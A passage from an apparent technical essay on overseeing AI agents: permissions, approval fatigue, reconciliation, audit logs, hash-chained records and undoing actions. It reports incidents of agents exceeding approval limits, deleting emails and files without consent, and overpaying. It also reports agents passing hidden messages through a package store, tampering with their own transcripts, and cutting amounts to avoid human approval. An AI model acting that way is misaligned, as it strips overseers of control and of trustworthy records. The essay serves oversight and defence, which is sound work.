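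Skverer also tried to find out which tools only read data and which change it, but the README files did not contain enough information to tell. Someone who wants to give an agent read-only access to one of these servers would have the same difficulty. Narrow permissions require a list of what each operation does, so they depend on the specified interfaces described in the first section.

### Where official guidance stands

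NIST has published general guidance on tokens but has not yet finished any for agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk from November. NIST now plans a project that will demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. Its page for the work, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page writes "SI", for superintelligence, where the February paper wrote "AI".)

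NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs. That is most of what the refund shop needs, although the guidelines are not specifically about agents. In late October, NIST published a second post in its series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), about the systems that would keep track of agents' identities.

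Governments have the same problem with their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government has no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies. There seems to be broad agreement that this work is important. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance among all the priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

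### What research offers and products lack

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, 20 of them from research papers. In May and June 2026 they also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

| Feature | The 21 systems | The five products |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort for the user | 12 | Mainly where a model reviews the requests or the user has no say |
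| Policies in a precisely defined form | 11 | Not visible from outside |
| Enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement | 12 | Mostly by asking the user each time |
| Permissions that users can change or revoke later | 6 | Most, with exceptions |

None of the 21 systems combines the first three features, though several have two. None has enforcement code that has been proved correct. Michael and Roesner consider such a proof worthwhile because the code is a small part of an agent and everything else depends on it. Researchers also neglect revocation. Of the six systems that clearly let users change their minds, two allow it only between sessions. With a system like those two, the shop's manager could not lower the refund cap while a faulty loop was running.

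The products were better at letting people change permissions but often made users choose between constant prompts and very little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but under it the agent created an email draft without asking and later said it had inferred permission from the request. Codex had a clearly labelled switch for automatic review by a model, but the switch applied to every tool in the session at once. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it from that session. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

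The refund shop has an easier task than these products. A personal assistant has to handle whatever its owner asks for, and few owners will write formal policies. The shop needs one policy for one job, and its most important limits are numbers. An engineer can easily write them once and have ordinary code enforce them, without a model judging the request.

### Do people read what they approve?

An agent can also get permission by asking a person. If a manager approves one refund, the permission covers only that refund and expires once the agent issues it. Clicking "Always allow" instead grants broad permission that doesn't expire.

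Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them.

A test with commands known to be dangerous gives better evidence. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports Anthropic's comparison of human testers with the classifier model that reviews commands in auto mode. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a more likely explanation for this drop than later commands being harder to recognise, because the classifier's rate stayed level throughout.

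Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to make the classifier the default for most of its plans. People may also take more care with their own computers than testers do. But human approval would be a weak safeguard even if the true catch rate were three times the reported 13.6%. The classifier is also incomplete as a safeguard, since it let 116 dangerous commands through.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, cites earlier research on security warnings, which found that people don't necessarily understand a request just because they see it, and that they pay less attention to a warning each time it returns. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed software practitioners about their own habits, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a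 need to keep moving more than growing trust.

Approval prompts can fail to prevent damage when they are too frequent or don't explain what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't know what it will do without opening the script. The reports come from people whose files were damaged, so they don't show how often approval works.

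For the shop, this means that a prompt should state the effect of a refund in business terms. "Approve `issue_refund(4471, 250, damaged)`?" is a poor prompt. A better one would state that the agent would return $250 to the customer, who paid $400 and has had no other refund, and that the shop can't recall the money afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

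### Approving an action or approving a scope

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The comparison is imperfect, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. Still, users who reject 39% of plans must be reading many of them.

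The shop's manager could therefore approve a scope each morning instead of 500 separate refunds. Until the shop closes, the agent may make refunds of up to $200 each, with totals capped at $8,000 an hour and $60,000 for the day. If about 20 refunds a day exceed $200, the manager makes about 21 decisions, including the morning approval, and has time to read each request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which users write rules in advance and a rule can either settle a later request or send it back to the user.

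The main weakness of a scope is that it has to be approved before anyone knows the details of a case. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside their assigned workspace and still did more than anyone had asked. The shop's agent can refund $60 for a lamp that arrived intact, and the morning's approval covers that refund. A manager who read every request carefully might notice the mistake, though the test results suggest that one who had already clicked through 50 requests would not. With the scope, the mistake still happens but costs $60, and a loop of such mistakes costs at most $8,000 in an hour.

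Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have made a similar trade. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. That suits a programmer who is watching the agent work, but nobody watches the refund agent, so the caps have to stop it.

When the agent reaches a cap, a manager has to decide whether to raise it, and a tired manager may approve the increase as automatically as any other request. The request should therefore show what used up the money. A hundred refunds averaging $80 over most of an hour probably mean the shop is busy. Forty refunds of exactly $200 in two minutes are almost certainly a fault, and the manager should revoke the agent's credential.

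## How can an overseer see what an agent did to the business?

Caps stop a fast loop, but a slower mistake can stay below all of them. Suppose the shop now has a rule that it pays a refund only after its warehouse has received the goods. One day the agent issues 500 refunds averaging $80. Every call fits the schema, meets the refund contract and returns a success code, and the day's total of $40,000 is normal. But the warehouse has scanned returned goods for only 430 of the refunded orders, so the shop has paid about $5,600 for 70 orders that customers haven't sent back.

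The payment log contains 500 successful refunds, and the warehouse's system contains 430 ordinary returns. The contract has no clause about returns because the refund server can't read the warehouse's system. Neither record looks wrong on its own, so somebody has to compare the two to find the loss.

### Comparing records that should agree

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two separately made records of the same events to find entries that appear in only one. The shop needs a key that identifies the same item in both, such as the order number plus the product code. A program can then list every refund without a return and every return without a refund.

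Comparing only the totals can hide errors, though it would be quicker. Suppose 20 of the 430 returns came from customers whom the agent had not refunded. The totals would still differ by 70, but 90 refunds, worth about $7,200, would have no matching return, and those 20 customers would still be waiting for their money.

Some mismatches are only delays. If a few parcels in the warehouse have not been scanned yet, they will drop off the list when the program runs again the next day. A shop that ran the comparison every hour would catch faults sooner, but its staff would also chase more parcels that were only waiting to be scanned.

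A business invariant is a condition that should hold across an organisation's records no matter which program changed them, such as "every refund has a returned item". The refund server can check the contract's invariants against its own database, but business invariants often span several systems, so a separate program has to test them on a schedule.

| Business invariant | Records to compare | What a mismatch could reveal |
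|---|---|---|
| Every refund has a returned item | Payments and warehouse scans | Money paid for goods that customers kept |
| Every returned item has a refund or a refusal | Warehouse scans and orders | Customers still waiting |
| The day's refunds equal the payment service's payouts | Orders and payments | Refunds made outside the agent's tool |
| The stock figure equals the goods on the shelves | Orders and a physical count | Goods on sale that the shop doesn't have |

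The third comparison would catch an agent that had found the finance team's key and sent refunds directly to the payment service, because those refunds would have no matching entry in the order database.

Reconciliation depends on the two records being independent. If the agent could mark goods as received, it could make the records agree when no parcel had arrived. The scanner registers a parcel but not its contents, so an empty box would pass until somebody opened it. The comparison also happens after the payment, when the shop may struggle to get its money back.

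### From a missing parcel to a tool call

The list of 70 refunds tells the manager how much money is missing but not why. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, recommend recording each piece of an agent's work as a trace, a method that engineers already use to follow a request through many computers. A trace covers the whole job, and each step within it is a span. One of the 70 refunds might leave this trace:

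```
Trace 8c21    refund on order 5120
  Span 1      get_order(5120)           paid $80, one kettle
  Span 2      get_return(5120)          status: label_created
  Span 3      issue_refund(5120, 80)    success, payment 90317
```

The manager can start from payment 90317, find the trace that contains it and read the steps before it. All 70 traces have the status `label_created` in the second span, while the other 430 have `received`. The agent had treated a printed shipping label as proof that the parcel had been returned. The manager can see this only because the log recorded what each tool returned. A log of only the calls would show the same three steps for all 500 refunds.

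Sadalage and Chandrasekaran want traces to also explain the agent's decisions. In their example, a bank's agent approves a $2.4 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) in about 30 seconds, and six months later a regulator asks why. An ordinary log would list which tables a service account queried and when. They recommend also recording the sources the agent consulted, the order of its checks and its full reasoning.

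The sources and checks are more valuable than the model's written reasoning, which can repeat the mistake the auditor is looking for. The refund agent might have written "the customer has returned the item" in all 500 traces, which would make the 70 bad refunds look justified. The status field shows what went wrong.

### Changes that no tool reply mentions

An agent's call can also trigger changes the agent didn't request. Suppose the shop's order system adds an item back to stock whenever somebody refunds it. After the 70 mistaken refunds, the stock figure is 70 too high, and the website may sell goods the warehouse doesn't have. The agent received only a success code for each refund.

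*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with the side effects of their actions. The tests used a free test version of ServiceNow, a platform on which companies manage equipment, support requests and user accounts. It contained over 4,000 business rules, which change records automatically under certain conditions, and 55 active workflows, which carry out longer processes. The agents couldn't see any of these rules or workflows.

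In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment, D and E, to an employee who has just enough clearance for both. Nobody may receive equipment above their clearance level. Assigning D gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers their clearance. A second workflow then removes any equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent then breaks the rule by assigning E, but both of its calls return success.

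The researchers gave four models 50 tasks like this, which took 13 actions on average. In one version the agent saw only the tools' replies. In the other it also saw a log of every relevant database change, with the table, field, old value and new value.

| Model | Completed, replies only | Completed, with change log | Completed without breaking a rule, replies only | Completed without breaking a rule, with change log |
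|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The paper's claim of up to seven times more success refers to tasks completed without breaking a rule. GPT-5.1 went from one such task to seven. The overall completion rate rose by a factor of at most 1.8, and even with the log, the best model failed or broke a rule in 70% of tasks. The tasks came from only ten templates, so small differences between the models mean little.

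These models date from late 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. A more capable agent might look up the employee's clearance again after each assignment. But it would have to suspect a change, because the tool's reply wouldn't show one.

In these tests the agent received the log, so they support human oversight only indirectly. If a model can't find the violation in the tools' replies, a manager reading the same replies probably can't either. In a second test, closer to an auditor's job, Gupta and colleagues gave models the records of 50 finished runs and asked which rule the agent had broken and which action had broken it. GPT-5.1 answered correctly for 4% of the runs with the replies alone and 42% with the change log. Three other models improved from 4–6% to 24–36%.

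This is good evidence that the missing information matters, though the auditor was a model. Every run also contained a violation by design, so the test can't show how often a reader of the change log would accuse an innocent agent.

### What an auditor needs to reach a verdict

A change log shows what changed, but an auditor also has to decide whether the changes were allowed and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit, derived from the parts of a complete verdict: the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible and how far the evidence can be trusted.

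| Condition | The auditor's question | What the refund shop would record |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The order, item, amount and reason |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Refused calls, retries and approvals, as well as successful refunds |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the shop's rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent, the session and any person who approved the refund |
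| Evidence integrity | Is the record intact? | Protection that reveals later changes |

Lifecycle coverage, which includes recording refused calls as well as successful ones, is easy to overlook because a log of successful calls seems complete. Suppose an agent requests a $250 refund, the server refuses it for lack of approval, and the agent then pays $195. A log of successful calls would show only a routine refund below the limit. An overseer needs the record of the refused call to see that the agent cut the amount to avoid asking a person, and that the customer may still be owed $55.

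The result about policy checkability is simple but has serious consequences. Let π be a rule, *F*<sub>π</sub> the set of fields that an auditor needs to decide it, and *L* the log. If any field in *F*<sub>π</sub> is absent from every relevant entry, then

π(*L*) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means undecidable. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the rule or broke it, however many entries the log contains.

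The shop requires a person to approve any refund above $200, so an auditor needs both the amount and the approval to check compliance. If the log has no field for approvals and 20 of the day's 500 refunds exceed $200, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule for those 20. The other 480 comply because the rule doesn't require approval for them. The formal result is therefore a little less severe than it sounds for a rule with exceptions, but the 20 refunds it affects are the ones the rule exists for. If the log also lacked amounts, nobody could tell from it whether any of the 500 complied.

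The shop should use the field to record who approved which refund, for what amount and when. If the field contained only "approved", an approval for $210 could seem to cover $2,100. The field won't help with refunds made before it was added.

Nian and colleagues tested whether such records slow an agent down. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy, and writes a signed record of the call and the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. For 500 refunds a day, the median delay would add up to about four seconds.

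Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave out the record. The evidence that Aegis works as a safeguard is weaker. It stopped all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had chosen, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would hold up about six of the shop's legitimate refunds each day. Aegis also records which program made a call more reliably than it records the chain of people and agents behind the call.

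The case that ordinary agent systems can't pass an audit is less direct. It relies partly on 617 security findings from six open-source projects, and most of those findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from a model. The scan didn't measure record-keeping, though such projects may well keep poor records too. All three of the paper's experiments use its authors' own tools, and nobody has yet used the five conditions to carry out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

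### What survives when the log is missing

Nian and colleagues also report tests without the usual logs. Their method slightly adjusts each agent's word choices, which leaves a statistical pattern in its text. An auditor with the right key can use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the text, counted in the small units that models write in, to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22% to 24% on attribution, while the alternatives scored 4% or less.

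This method could help a company that receives a report from several agents and needs to know which agent introduced an error. It would not show the refund shop whether a manager approved a $250 refund. The researchers say the method can't check policies or repair altered records. The agents must also leave the patterns when they write the text, so the shop would have to prepare in advance, and keeping a log would be easier.

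### A deleted email and a shell command

The form of a tool call affects how much anyone can learn from its record. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that companies selling agents deposit money behind specific promises, such as never deleting anything without permission. If a user reports a broken promise, a program checks the log and, if it finds a breach, pays the user from the deposit. Because the program must decide without interpreting prose, the scheme is a useful test of what a log can establish.

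One of their nine case studies concerns an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs whose agent deleted her emails. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believes that it lost the instruction when it summarised a long conversation. Suppose the agent's log contained one of these two entries:

```
delete_email(message_id = 58213)      approval: none
run_shell("sh tidy_inbox.sh")         approval: none
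```

From the first entry, a program can detect that the agent deleted message 58213 without permission. From the second, it can detect only that the agent ran a command without permission, because the entry doesn't show which emails, if any, the script deleted.

Requiring approval for the command doesn't fully solve this. In another of the cases, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that erased its user's home directory. A log could prove that the user had approved that exact command, but not that they had agreed to lose the files.

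Other cases show how the right fields can settle one question and leave another open.

| Incident | What a structured record could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320 | Whether the payment exceeded a cap | Why the agent paid so much |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a store of software packages | Whether an agent wrote to a store meant only for downloads | Nothing unusual would appear in a list of addresses, since the store was allowed |
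| An agent published an article attacking a software maintainer | What the agent published | Whether the article was defamatory |

These are the researchers' readings of published reports. They did not rerun the incidents with better logs, so the table shows what someone could have noticed from a record, but not whether anyone would have noticed it in time.

For shells and other general-purpose tools, the record is better kept in the system that changes. A mail server can log each deletion whether it came from a typed call, a script or a person. The shop's order database can store the old and new values of every changed field, along with the credential used to change it. If the agent has its own credential, the auditor can link the change to the agent even when the tool's log is useless.

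### How much do structured records help?

Across three benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' checks found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. With more structured records, they found one in 79.8%. The gain was much larger in customer service.

| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks planted in an agent's reading (AgentDojo) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested again |
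| Airline and retail service (τ³-bench) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

The planted attacks had known goals, such as sending a particular link, so an ordinary record of the tool call was usually enough evidence. The service agents broke rules about consent and eligibility, and the evidence of these violations was often buried in conversation. One change added a tool that the agent used to ask the customer for permission and receive a structured answer. A program could then check that the permission came before the action and covered the same session, tool and arguments.

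For a refund agent, the relevant result is the rise from 18% to 60%, which is a strong argument for recording approvals as data. The checks still missed two in five of the runs with violations. Three language models decided by majority vote which customer-service and office runs contained a violation. In samples of 30 runs of each type, they agreed with human reviewers on 27 customer-service runs and 24 office runs.

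False alarms rose only from 20 to 22 of the 298 runs without a violation. Most of them also came from information that existed only in prose. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The check flagged the email because her address was missing from the structured list of permitted recipients.

### Who can alter the log?

A complete record is of little use to an overseer if the agent can edit it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR found that some agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

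One protection is to link the entries with fingerprints, which cryptographers call hashes. A function *H* turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone changes the text. If *T<sub>n</sub>* is the *n*th entry, its fingerprint in the chain is

*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> ∥ *H*(*T<sub>n</sub>*))

where ∥ means joining two pieces of text. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. Someone who changes the amount in the third refund of the day therefore changes the third fingerprint and every later one.

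The owner of the log could still alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain. Hua and colleagues' system therefore signs the latest fingerprint after every entry and sends it to the user, so a rewritten log no longer matches the user's copy. It also notifies the user of each call before running it, because an operator could otherwise make a call and never record it. With one popular agent program, the signatures added 49 milliseconds per call, about 1.3% of the time the agent took without them.

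The shop has no outside user to hold its fingerprints, but its accountant could keep one from each day. That would reveal later changes to the log without giving the accountant access to any customer's data. However, fingerprints can't show whether an entry was correct when it was recorded. If a faulty harness records $6 for a $60 refund, the chain will preserve the error, and the shop will find it only by comparing the log with the payment service's records.

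### Logging standards and legal duties

A common format would let the shop search traces from its refund agent alongside those from a supplier's agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for this kind of record, is writing such a format. Its rules for AI set shared names for model calls, agent steps and tool calls. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions to these rules, including details of tool calls and support for the Model Context Protocol.

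The format is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists its status as "Development". In June 2026 the project moved these rules to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A shop can use the format now but should expect some names to change. It will also have to define its own fields for events such as a manager's approval or a warehouse scan.

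The European Union's AI Act is also behind schedule. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 19, the system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on personal data, say otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

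Neither duty applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October.

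The refund agent probably falls outside these rules. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists recruitment, employee evaluation, access to education and critical infrastructure among the areas they cover. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would come under recruitment.

Even where Article 12 applies, the company chooses most of the fields in its logs. The article prescribes specific contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. A company could therefore keep automatic logs for years and still be unable to check a rule like the shop's $200 limit.

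*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual technical logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI share the work. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but serious failures often come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody properly exercised. No court has settled this legal argument, but the practical point is sound. If the shop's log records that a manager approved a $250 refund but not what the prompt showed them, an auditor can't tell whether they had a fair chance to spot the problem.

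### What fuller records cost

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. A refund trace may contain a customer's name, address, complaint and photographs of their home. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete audit records can conflict with the European data-protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, limited access and recording only what the policy requires, but they have not shown which of these measures preserve enough evidence.

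The shop can avoid much of the conflict because its rules depend on few personal details. The audit log needs the order number, item, amount, approval and return status. The shop can keep names and photographs separately, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. But if a customer and the shop disagree about whether a photograph showed a broken lamp, the auditor may be unable to see the photograph needed to settle it.

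Storage is a smaller problem. In the ServiceNow test, updating a single support incident produced 88 logged changes across four tables. If each refund produced as many, the shop would log 44,000 changes a day and about eight million in six months. At 200 bytes each, they would take up 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Full conversations and photographs would need far more space, but a shop that refunds $40,000 a day can afford that.

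A manager who spent one second on each of the 44,000 entries in a day's log would need more than 12 hours to read it. Gupta and colleagues had to shorten their logs even for models, so they left out background tables, where some actions changed hundreds of entries. A shop that does the same should still store the full record, since a table that looks irrelevant today may be needed to explain missing stock next month.

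With reconciliation, an overseer has to read only the 70 refunds without a return, which would take two hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. A program that groups these refunds by their traces would reduce the reading further, because all 70 traces contain the status `label_created` and the refunds have the same cause.

The 430 refunds that match a return can still be wrong in ways that no rule covers. The manager could read ten of them in full each day, chosen at random, in about 20 minutes. If 2% of the matching refunds contain an error that a careful reader would recognise, the manager would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one on any given day and about a 94% chance over two weeks.

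## When can an agent's actions be undone?

The manager now has a list of 70 refunds that the agent should not have paid, and wants to reverse them. One was for an $80 kettle. The order system added a kettle to the stock count, the payment service sent the customer $80, and the agent emailed the customer to confirm the refund.

The shop can restore the stock figure by setting it back to its earlier value. It can't reverse the payment, only compensate for it by asking the customer to return the money. This offsets the loss but takes staff time and may annoy the customer. The shop can't recall the email once the customer has read it. Disclosures of private information are the most serious effects of this kind. If the agent had sent one customer's address to another, the recipient would still know the address even if the shop deleted the message from its outbox.

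### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the full prior state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The person or program undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. The third requirement is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

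The kettle payment meets only the requirement for a record. The shop knows what its balance was, but it has no authority over the customer's bank account, and the customer may have spent the money. An audit log can help the manager find a mistake even when nobody can reverse it.

The same action can be reversible for one party and not for another, because only one may have the authority to undo it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway had a copy of the database and could restore it, but Crane could only wait for Railway to do so.

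Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The refund shop's tools might fall into them like this:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing an internal note |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Booking a courier who charges $5 for a cancellation |
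| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Paying a refund |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

An action takes the class of its worst effect. Routine notifications don't count towards this, so a refund doesn't become R4 just because the customer gets a receipt. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise is classed as R4.

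### The 70 refunds, held or paid

If the shop had held every refund for 24 hours before paying it, the comparison with the warehouse scans would have found the 70 refunds in time. The manager would have cancelled them, and the full $5,600 would have stayed in the shop's account.

Without the hold, the manager has to write to 70 customers. If 42 of them repay an average of $80 each, the result is:

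42 × $80 = $3,360 recovered

28 × $80 = $2,240 lost

The loss shrinks if some of the other 28 customers later return their goods, because the shop would then have paid them early rather than wrongly.

A hold helps only if the shop finds the mistake in time. If the comparison runs daily at 6 pm, a refund issued at 6.05 pm on Monday first appears in it at 6 pm on Tuesday, five minutes before the money leaves. With an hourly comparison, the manager would have at least 23 hours to stop the refund.

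The hold also makes the 430 customers who did return their goods wait an extra day for their refunds, which total about $34,400. The shop also has to change the agent's emails. If the agent writes "we have refunded you" as soon as the hold begins, the shop can still cancel the payment, but the customer has already read that it was made. The agent should instead write that the refund is being processed, then confirm it once the money has been sent.

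### From transactions to sagas

Databases can undo unfinished work by grouping changes into a transaction, which is made either completely or not at all. Suppose the refund software raises the refunded total on an order and then writes a log entry, both in one transaction. If the server crashes between the two steps, the database removes the first change when it restarts. While the transaction is open, the database can also stop other programs from acting on half-finished changes.

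This protection ends when the transaction commits, which makes its changes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each update before replying to the agent. When they then sent `ROLLBACK`, which cancels an open transaction, there was none left to cancel. An ordinary transaction also covers only one database, so it can't take $80 back from a customer's card. A method called two-phase commit extends transactions across several systems by having all of them prepare before any commits. But it adds overhead, and one slow system can block the others.

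Long jobs are a further problem because, as Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) pointed out in *SAGAS*, long-lived transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones. A return can take two weeks, and the shop can't lock its kettle stock for that long. *SAGAS* proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. If the job stops partway, compensating transactions amend what it has already done.

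Let *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the steps, and *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on their compensations. If step *j* fails, the system runs

*C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a broken lamp for a more expensive one. The agent reserves the new lamp, books a courier to collect the old one, and then tries to charge the customer's card the $20 difference, but the bank declines it. The system cancels the courier and then releases the new lamp. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones, and the courier's booking may refer to the reservation.

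The shop still pays the courier's $5 cancellation fee. Other transactions can also run between the steps of a saga, so another customer may have seen the lamp listed as sold out and bought one elsewhere, and compensation can't recover that sale.

### Sagas for agents

A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent usually chooses them as it goes. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals with this by having a model plan the whole job first. It pairs each planned step with a compensation and uses separate agents to validate the work. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and train that go with it.

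The tests were scheduling puzzles. In one, a family has to get home for Thanksgiving dinner after the father's flight is delayed three hours. Claude 3.7's plan sent the mother to the airport with the turkey unattended in the oven and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive. Such errors are a good reason to keep a job's state and constraints outside the model's memory, but the tests are weak evidence that compensation works because they involved no real bookings to cancel.

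*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent choose its steps freely and logs every tool call. When a call fails, the system retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, ordinary code runs a compensating action for each completed call, latest first. Developers can declare these pairs in a tool's description, for example that `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`. Otherwise, a language model works them out.

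In the hardest test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two to pass. A plain agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three attempts, even when its prompt included recovery instructions. With the same model, SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all the methods failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but the results show that a better model doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

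Success rates in easier tests can be misleading. On simulated telecom support tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but the benchmark also counts a run as successful if the agent hands the problem to a person and leaves no side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

Three of RAC's four authors work for WSO2, which publishes RAC's code. They couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run, so they compared RAC with a version they had repaired. In one run without the usual limits, the repaired version carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. At $5 per cancelled courier, this would cost the shop $170,000, so the shop should cap compensations as well as refunds.

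RAC also makes the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite. But a wire transfer may have no opposite either, and a rollback would skip it. For a shop that handles money, it is safer to treat unknown tools as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, even though this means more approvals.

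A saga would not have reversed the 70 refunds by itself, because it starts compensating when a step fails, and all 70 calls returned success. RAC can also look for errors that a developer has described in a prompt, but nobody at the shop had described this one.

### Undo as a way to try again

Undo can also help an agent finish its work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built agents that repair failing cloud systems, where a wrong repair can make the failure worse. Their system records the current state, lets the agent run up to 20 commands, and then scores the severity of the problem:

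μ(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>|*A*| + *w*<sub>2</sub>|*V*| + *w*<sub>3</sub>|*L*|

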